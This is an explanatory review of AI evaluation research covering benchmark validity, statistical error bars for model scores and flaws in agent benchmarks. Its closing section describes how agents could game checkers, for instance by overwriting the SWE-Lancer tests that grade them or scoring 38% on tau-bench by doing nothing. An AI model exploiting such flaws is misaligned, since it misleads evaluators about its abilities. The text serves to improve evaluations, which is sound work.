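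For AI, they propose building tests around particular uses and following users over longer periods. They would break a vague target such as misinformation into parts that need different methods. Evaluators can check the facts in a model's output, but they need experiments to find out whether people believe a false claim, and research on the surrounding platforms to learn how the claim spreads. They would also use experience after one release to improve the tests before the next. For example, if monitoring shows that programmers often misunderstand AI-written code that works, developers should start testing whether code is easy to read.

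Testing AI models is expensive. A single run of Stanford's HELM suite on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees, even though Anthropic and Microsoft provided their models for free, and used 20,000 hours on specialized chips. Since nobody can test every use, Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk fields such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable groups.

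The comparison with cars is limited because bad advice from a chatbot may leave no record, unlike crash deaths, which police can count. Weidinger and colleagues themselves note that developers deliberately leave the uses of generative AI open, that the same prompt can produce different answers, and that risks may emerge only through long-term interaction with a user.

### How bad are existing benchmarks?

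In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks, 16 for general-purpose models and eight for other AI systems, against 46 criteria. The criteria came from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two authors reviewed each benchmark and agreed on a score of 0, 5, 10 or 15 for each criterion.

MMLU had the lowest overall quality score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, got 11.0. Companies reported results on both without mentioning the difference. The developers of 14 of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated their runs nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and four more had a script for only some of the results.

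Many of these faults are easy to fix, and the team published a checklist. But the criteria all have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as reporting statistical significance. Reuel and colleagues also did not judge construct validity, because that would require experts in each subject. A high score means that a benchmark is well documented and usable, but it could still measure the wrong thing.

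In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the validity of AI benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and found 2,189 candidates. A language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
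| Give evidence or arguments for its validity | 53.4% |
| Compare it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

When a paper gave a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. Including the papers that gave none, about 59% of the benchmarks had no widely accepted definition.

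The share with statistics is far lower than in *BetterBench*, where ten of 24 benchmarks had at least repeated runs or some measure of uncertainty. Part of the gap is probably due to differences in sampling, since Reuel and colleagues prioritized widely used benchmarks.

Many developers also chose questions that were easy to get, with 12.3% relying entirely on such data and another 27.0% relying on it in part. This can distort results. For example, the AIME is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so its numbers keep the arithmetic simple, and a good score on it doesn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

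Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, including defining the ability being tested, checking for contamination, studying the model's errors and separately measuring other skills the test requires. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, its developer should check how many failures are only formatting mistakes. The researchers applied their recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics. They were less sure that it measured "logical reasoning". Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

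The review has weaknesses. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its main weakness is that it recorded only what the papers reported, and a developer who gives no argument for a test may still have built a good one. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which is too strong a conclusion.

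A more direct check is whether tests of the same concept agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, but for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative. Tests of reasoning and knowledge had the opposite problem, since reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another.

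One of the bias tests was BBQ, the stereotype test that some Anthropic models had passed without answering. A typical question is who is strong, given that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

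Some tests did work. Benchmarks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, gave results clearly distinct from those for reasoning or knowledge. Low agreement among bias tests may also mean that "bias" covers several unrelated behaviors, in which case the tests could be sound and the shared name misleading. Desai and colleagues cannot tell whether the tests or the name is at fault, because the tests' developers rarely defined their concepts precisely enough.

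### Worst case or ordinary use?

Apollo Research also wanted evaluators to establish what a test measures. The main difference is in which uses of a model matter most. METR and Apollo care about the highest score $s(M,e)$ that model $M$ could reach under any method $e$. Weidinger and colleagues care more about results across actual use,

$$\sum_e w_e\, s(M,e),$$

where $w_e$ is the share of real use that takes the form $e$.

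The same data can look reassuring by one standard and alarming by the other. Bean and colleagues praise a set of dangerous-capability tests by Phuong and colleagues for its clear definitions. In repeated trials, the models' best results came from outputs they rarely produced, so the models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, an ordinary user would call it useless for the job, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts and recognize a success has about a 63% chance of getting at least one ($1-0.999^{1000}$).

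Refusals cause a similar conflict. METR counts them as successes in a capability test, but for a patient with a harmless medical question, a refusal is a failure.

The remedies differ too. Incident databases work for harms that are common and survivable, but they come too late for a catastrophe that must never happen. A hospital can't use a test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet to judge the model's advice to patients. Neither kind of test can replace the other, and Wallach and colleagues' framework helps mainly by making evaluators write down which one they are running. With memorization, for example, they have to choose between text that appears in any use and text that an adversary can efficiently recover.

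### Do flawed benchmarks still track progress?

Wallach and colleagues often heard the reply that current evaluations may be flawed but "kind of work". The machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt has made a stronger case for them, which *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) summarizes. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) accepts this argument for ImageNet. A model's ImageNet score is a poor guide to its error rate on other images, but a model that scores higher than others there tends to do so elsewhere too, which is enough to track engineering progress.

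For language models, the best evidence comes from combining many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard test link the two, so the method can compare models that never took the same test. The estimated abilities rose in a straight line over time, although the method used no data on dates or computing power. Epoch now uses the method to publish a regularly updated index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index's scale is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

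Desai and colleagues' results partly support the reply. If tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in nearly the same order, a reasoning test that accidentally measures knowledge will still show which models are better overall.

But according to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and rival companies train on different data. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that rankings within a benchmark were fairly steady even with fewer questions, but often disagreed with rankings based on other benchmarks' questions about the same use. The correlation was sometimes near zero or negative. The argument that rankings are stable is weakest for safety, where tests with the same label often disagree. Rankings also cannot support the decisions that worry METR and Apollo, because knowing that one model is more capable than another doesn't show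 whether either is below a danger threshold.

So the reply is convincing for general capability, but much less so for safety or for claims about absolute levels of performance. Researchers could settle how far it extends by recording benchmark scores before release and comparing them with later outcomes in real use, such as code that maintainers accept or errors in a clinic. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, so the score overstates success. That finding would not refute the reply if agents with higher scores also got more of their changes accepted.

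A narrow test should also predict the outcome it is meant to measure better than a general index like Epoch's does. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the effect of general ability from the scores before comparing benchmarks. If the remaining differences on BBQ predicted which models treat people unfairly in practice, the test would be measuring bias after all. Otherwise, companies that report BBQ as their only bias result would have no evidence about bias in their models.

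## How uncertain is a test score, and how should that be reported?

Apollo Research wanted evaluators to back their results with confidence estimates, but its post didn't explain how to calculate them. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, supplied most of the formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Almost all of them came from other sciences, where they are standard. In Miller's view, AI researchers treat evaluations as contests and print the highest score in bold, usually without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

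Suppose model A answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 75%. B might be better, or it might have been lucky with these questions.

### The standard error of one score

Miller treats the questions as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite population of similar questions. The score on the test is then an estimate of $\mu$, the average score over the whole population. The score on question $i$ has two parts,

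$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the average the model would get if it answered the question many times, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of a single attempt. For $n$ independent questions with average score $\bar s$, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}.$$

If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is almost exactly $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. For model A it is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/200}$, or 3.2 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many questions.

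A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so A's runs from 63.6% to 76.4%. If an evaluator repeated the whole test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of these intervals would contain $\mu$. The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which averages of many independent draws approximately follow according to the central limit theorem.

Miller suggests printing the number of questions and putting the standard error in parentheses below each score. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* objects that when developers' charts have error bars at all, they usually show one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, and for model A it would run from 66.8% to 73.2%. A reader who mistakes it for a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as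 precise as it is.

### Questions that come in groups

Many tests ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so five questions about one passage give less information than five unrelated questions. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data of this kind:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

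Here $D_c$ is the sum of the differences $s_i-\bar s$ over the questions in group $c$. When answers in the same group tend to be right or wrong together, these differences add up instead of canceling out, and the standard error grows.

For groups of equal size $m$, survey researchers use a simpler rule: the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0 if answers within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. If the 200 questions come in groups of five with $\rho=0.3$, A's standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{2.2}$ and rises from 3.2 to 4.8 points. The test is then as informative as 91 independent questions.

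Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models' scores with and without a correction for questions that share a passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the correction for each test.

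Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found an even wider range of $\rho$. It was about 0.74 for a small model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates, and about 0.04 for tasks from the same software project on SWE-bench Verified. But even a small $\rho$ matters when groups are large. SWE-bench Verified averages about 42 tasks per project, so the standard error for a score of 80.9% would rise from 1.8 points to roughly 2.8 when predicting performance on other projects. The projects also differ greatly in size, which increases the uncertainty further.

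Clustered methods need many groups. When Qiu drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which has much the same purpose as a clustered standard error, raised this to 85%. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from only two projects, intervals from the same kind of resampling contained the target score 53% of the time, because it is hard to estimate how much projects vary from only two of them.

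Qiu proposes estimating $\rho$ from other data, such as a pilot study or the published results of earlier models, and widening the interval accordingly. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic tests with few templates. It worked less well for estimating the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%. Such low coverage is a serious problem for dangerous-capability tests, because an attacker may need only one success.

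### Asking the same question again

Evaluators can also have the model answer each question $K$ times and use its average score on that question. The squared standard error is then

$$SE^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}.$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much questions differ in difficulty for the model, and $\sigma_i^2$ measures how much the model's score on question $i$ varies between attempts. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second kind of variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

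When a model answers each of 200 questions ten times, the standard error should be calculated from the 200 question averages, because the 2,000 answers are not independent results.

For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, evaluators can remove the luck by scoring the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Miller advises against trying to reduce luck by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At temperature zero, the model will always get a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and will always get it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature, so the evaluator has gained no precision and can no longer gain any by repeating questions.

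### Comparing two models

If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}.$$

B's standard error is 3.1 points, so the 5-point gap has a standard error of 4.5. The gap divided by its standard error, called $z$, is 1.1. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96.

But A and B answered the same questions, and models tend to find the same ones hard. The gap is therefore less sensitive to the choice of questions than either score is. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference on each question:

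$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' answers. With $r=0.7$, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and $z$ rises to 2.0.

With a correlation of 0.7, both models get about 133 of the same 200 questions right and about 43 of the same questions wrong. Only the remaining 24 questions help show which model is better, and B gets 17 of them right while A gets 7.

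| Analysis of the 5-point gap | Standard error | $z$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.5 | 1.1 | −3.7 to 13.7 |
| Paired, $r=0.7$ | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 to 9.8 |
| Paired, in groups of five, $\rho=0.3$ for the differences | 3.6 | 1.4 | −2.1 to 12.1 |

The same two scores can therefore support or fail to support a claim that B is better. A reader who has only the two percentages has to use the independent analysis, because the paired analysis requires either the results for each question or the correlation. Miller asks developers to report the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation alongside the scores.

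Miller also uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how raw scores can mislead. Dreadnought leads by about three points on two tests and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. Galleon's lead is on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. One of the other tests has 164 questions, and the other has 2,500, made up of 250 problems repeated in several languages.

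Comparing models on many tests also makes it more likely that some differences will be due to chance. If two equally good models take 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied a standard correction for this across its main comparisons and labeled the remaining analyses exploratory.

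### How many questions a test needs

Miller's last tool is power analysis, which shows before a test is run how small a difference it could reliably detect. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ between two models, a test needs

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}{\delta}\right)^2 V,\qquad V=\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

independent questions, if each model answers every question $K$ times. The two $z$ values set the acceptable risk of error. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average luck terms of the two models.

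Miller calculated that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three points, and concluded that new tests should have at least 1,000. But Miller used 1/9 for $\omega^2$, which should be 1/12 under the paper's assumptions (scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, no random variation in a model's score on a given question, and a correlation of 0.5). The correct number is about 727, which many tests also fall short of.

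For A and B, $V$ is about 0.12, so reliably detecting a five-point difference takes about 376 questions. With 200 questions, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about seven points. With the grouping from the table, a five-point difference requires about 830 questions. Published tests are often much smaller. The AIME mathematics exam has 15 questions, for which the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 25 points, though the formula is unreliable with so few questions.

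### When the test is small

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) agreed with Miller that scores need error bars but objected to basing them on the central limit theorem (CLT) when a test is small. They argued that small tests are becoming more common because expert questions are expensive. One set of 510 labeled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

The failure is clearest when a model gets all 20 questions right. The standard error is $\sqrt{1\times0/20}=0$, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers can't establish that the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and from the AIME. They also found intervals that extended above 100%.

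They recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927:

$$\frac{\bar s+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\bar s(1-\bar s)+z^2},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The usual method calculates the standard error as if the observed score were the true one. Wilson's method calculates it separately for each possible true rate, and includes in the interval every rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. For 20 right answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. Similarly, if a model fails all 20 dangerous tasks in a safety test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 16%.

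Bowyer and colleagues also tested the methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Wilson intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small tests. *Bootstrapping*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, did about as badly as the usual method.

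For grouped questions and paired models, they found no simple replacement like Wilson's and recommended Bayesian methods. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a statement of which success rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior makes every rate equally plausible, 20 right answers out of 20 give an interval of about 84% to 99.9%. The analysis can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which for A and B is about 87% if the analyst ignores the pairing.

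Bowyer and colleagues simulated data from the same kind of model that the Bayesian methods assume, which gave those methods some advantage. When the researchers varied the assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests, since they accept the usual formulas for tests with thousands of questions. For A's score on 200 independent questions, Wilson's interval is 63.3% to 75.9%, almost the same as Miller's. The comparison with B is more sensitive to the method because it depends on only 24 questions. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would occur about 6% of the time by exact calculation, but about 4% by the paired formula. B's lead is therefore significant at the conventional 5% level only under the paired formula. It would be reasonable to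 report such a result as suggestive and run more questions.

### Pooling small amounts of data

Small samples are hard to avoid in agent tests because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), presents a method and free software for handling such samples.

Evaluation results are usually nested. A model makes several attempts at each task, the tasks belong to benchmarks, and the benchmarks belong to domains such as coding or reasoning. HiBayES analyzes all the levels together. In simplified form, the model for several domains is

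$$\text{correct}_j\sim\text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=d_j,\qquad d_j\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma).$$

In domain $j$, the AI system attempts $n_j$ tasks and has a chance $p_j$ of getting each one right. Its ability in that domain is $d_j$, and its abilities across domains vary around an average $\mu$ with a spread of $\sigma$. The software estimates $p_j$, $d_j$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together.

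As a result, domains with little data borrow information from the others, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. Each estimate is roughly a weighted average of the domain's own score and the overall average, with a weight on its own score of

$$w_j=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+SE_j^2}.$$

Suppose an AI system averages 60% overall, and its scores in individual domains typically differ from that average by 10 points. It then gets nine out of ten tasks right in a new domain. Ten tasks are weak evidence, so the estimate for that domain is only about 69%. If it got 900 out of 1,000 right, the estimate would be about 89%.

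Luettgau and colleagues tried HiBayES on three examples. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding problems and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers is about 78%, close to the reasoning score because most of the questions tested reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance was about midway between the two scores, with a wide interval. That estimate is better if coding and reasoning matter equally, but whether they do depends on a judgment about what "overall" means, which can't be made on statistical grounds.

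Another example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions. With this much data, the hierarchical model gave much the same differences as ordinary tests.

The most useful example is GAIA, a set of 165 agent tasks. Four AI systems attempted each task about ten times per setting, and on most tasks a system either always succeeded or always failed. In Miller's terms, nearly all the variance was between tasks, so adding tasks would improve the estimate of average performance more than repeating them would. Luettgau and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed each task its own success rate, and it fitted the data better than one that didn't. They also found that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

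*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a related method meant to work with even fewer attempts. Its estimates from five attempts per task closely followed those from 80.

Luettgau and colleagues thought Miller's approach was only a start, partly because, in their view, it assumes normally distributed data. This overstates the difference, since Miller's formulas require many independent questions or groups but not normally distributed scores. Their stronger criticism is that if a company sets a danger threshold at 25%, a score of 24.9% shouldn't count as safe when 25.1% counts as dangerous. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, but the company still has to decide how high a probability it will accept.

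In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues call two AI systems equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But if each system were tested on only five tasks, both intervals would be so wide that very different systems could pass this check. It is safer to estimate the difference between the systems directly, as Bowyer and colleagues do.

Priors can also matter a great deal when there is little data. In the Claude example, the prior on $\sigma$ implied that domains would differ by only a few percentage points, but the observed gap was 37 points. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior, but 20 per domain might not have. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking whether a prior makes sensible predictions before using it, and argue that stating priors openly lets others challenge them.

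UK AISI's own summary of *HiBayES* suggests that the framework could eventually use automated benchmarks to predict the results of human uplift studies. That would save a lot of money, but checking the predictions would first require enough uplift studies.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The methods described so far estimate performance on a wider population of questions, but some readers only want to know how a model does on one particular test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues named these two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all questions similar to those.

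A score can estimate either quantity, but the uncertainty is different. In Miller's notation, the squared standard errors are

$$\text{benchmark: }\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{nK},\qquad\text{generalized: }\frac{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}.$$

If model A gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with a standard error of zero. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 3.2 points, because a different set of 200 questions would give a different score. An evaluator who runs each question only once can't estimate the standard error of benchmark accuracy, because a single attempt doesn't show how much the model's answers vary between runs.

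Keller and colleagues ran 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including the science test GPQA-Diamond. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company can then truthfully report that its model scored higher on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that the model is better at science questions of this kind.

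The report's main technical proposal is to use generalized linear mixed models, which many other fields use already. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_j-b_i,\qquad b_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\tau^2),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that AI system $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\theta_j$ is the system's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. This is the curve from educational testing with a fixed steepness. It is also closely related to HiBayES, which uses the same family of models with priors.

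Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data, where they could check the estimates against the truth, and on the results from the 22 models. It gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy, with narrower intervals than simple averages gave. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve for difficulties in the formula above, and are trustworthy only if the model fits. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

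The fitted models can also help evaluators diagnose a test. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI systems. Chemistry questions were harder for the systems than physics or biology ones.

Two tasks in another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, had the same average score of about 83%, but their results varied in different ways. On word problems about simple tables, the systems were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, they were less consistent from one attempt to the next. The formulas imply that adding questions would make the table score more precise, while repeating attempts would help more with the logic score.

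Generalized accuracy is narrower than it may sound. Statisticians can define a population of "similar" questions, but benchmark developers rarely draw a random sample from it. Bean and colleagues found that developers often use whatever questions are easy to get. A narrow interval around a SWE-bench Verified score therefore doesn't indicate how well an agent would do on private code in another programming language.

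### Errors that no interval covers

All these methods deal with variation that evaluators can observe or model. They don't detect a systematic error, or *bias*, that affects every question or every run in the same way. The expected squared error of a score is

$$\text{bias}^2+SE^2,$$

and adding questions reduces only the second term.

Measuring the wrong thing is one source of bias, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for it. For the models that passed a stereotype test without answering, the usual formula would have given a standard error of zero. Wilson's method would have given a wider interval, but still for the wrong quantity.

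Weak elicitation can also cause errors far larger than the standard error. A new prompting method raised Gemini Ultra's MMLU score by five points, although the score's standard error was about 0.3 points if the questions were independent. A 95% interval around the earlier score would have missed the later one by more than four points. Evaluators can account for ordinary variation between prompts by testing a sample of them and treating the prompt as another source of variance, which HiBayES and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* allow. But evaluators can learn little from ordinary prompts about how well the model would score with the best method someone might find later.

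Contamination can even make a score look more precise. Suppose 20% of the 200 questions were in A's training data and A now gets all of those right. Its score rises from 70% to 76%, and its standard error falls slightly, from 3.2 to 3.0 points. One solution is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that tests models on data their developers can't see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes such as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

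## What did critics find wrong with tests of AI agents?

A question set like MMLU gives every model the same text and expects a letter back. An agent test has more moving parts. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the agent works for an airline. It talks to a simulated passenger, looks up bookings and rules, and may issue a refund or change a ticket. A program then compares the airline's database with the state it should be in. Each part of such a test can distort the score:

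- The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.
- The sandbox, the closed computer environment in which the agent acts, can leak answers or break down halfway through a task.
- The automatic checker has to judge a changed database or a piece of software, and it may accept wrong results or reject right ones.
- Cost matters because an agent that spends more can often score higher, and because evaluators rarely repeat an expensive test.
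- Results vary between runs, even when nobody has changed the task or the agent.

### Cheap retries against complex agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, studied agents that had done well on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents debug their code, reflect on their mistakes or search through alternative solutions. The team, based at Princeton University, compared three of them with much simpler programs:

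- *Retry* calls the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests that come with the problem.
- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5, so that the attempts differ more.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the code fails.

Warming's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best complex agent. Two of the complex agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its new agent with warming or the other two simple programs on HumanEval. Researchers had credited planning and reflection for gains that plain repetition could also produce. Planning and reflection might still help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench.

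Repeated tries work well whenever an agent can check its own answers. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost nothing on its first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. More tries cost more money, so an accuracy score without a cost doesn't show whether an agent is better or just had a larger budget. Kapoor and colleagues asked evaluators to report accuracy and cost, along with the number of tokens used, so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

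### Shortcuts and irreproducible results

Machine-learning researchers normally keep some test data, called a held-out set, hidden from developers. This is especially important for agent tests, because they often have only a few hundred tasks and a developer can write solutions to known tasks directly into the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the public ones. A changed version of the booking site may be enough to test an agent that only books flights, but testing an agent for the whole web requires new kinds of task. Of 17 agent benchmarks, five had a suitable held-out set or plans for one, and seven had neither a held-out set nor any sign that one would be added.

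WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. Its top agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points above its nearest rival, but it contained hand-written routines for the benchmark's tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, it added "/user/" and the name to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. STeP's developers set out to build routines for tasks they knew in advance, so they weren't cheating. But a company that chose a web agent from the leaderboard could easily misread the score.

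Many published scores were also higher than the best of five reruns by Kapoor and colleagues. The developers of both LATS and STeP had counted some failed tasks as successes and left out a few others. WebArena's copy of Reddit limited how often an agent could post, so an agent was more likely to fail if several posting tasks came in a row, and its score depended partly on the order of the tasks. Few developers reported error bars, perhaps because of the cost. At a limit of $4 per task, one run of an agent on the more than 2,000 tasks of the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000.

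### Credit for doing nothing

A year later, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned from the agents to the tests themselves. A sound test, in their account, satisfies

$$\text{has the ability}\iff\text{completes the task}\iff\text{passes the check}.$$

A test lacks *task validity* if an agent without the ability being tested can complete the task by a shortcut, or if the task is impossible even for an agent with the ability. It lacks *outcome validity* if the checker passes bad work or rejects good work.

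Their checklist turns these conditions into practical steps. Developers should clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. Ideally, they should also write a program that solves each task, to prove the task is solvable. If a language model grades the results, they should measure how accurate and consistent its grading is. The checklist also covers reporting, such as statistical significance and the likely effect of any remaining flaws.

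Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of them. That agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

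| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Impossible tasks give credit for an unchanged database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | An agent could score 100% without doing any job |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The checker varies the numbers it feeds in, but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Share of correct code overstated by 31 points |
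| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | 13 of 46 tasks broke when live websites changed | Score of a leading open-source agent understated by 28 points |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting the flaw, but not how much the flaw raised the scores of agents that were trying to do the work. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from rechecking real agents' results, so they are better estimates of actual error. The paper's summary reports errors of up to 100% in relative terms without separating the two kinds of figure.

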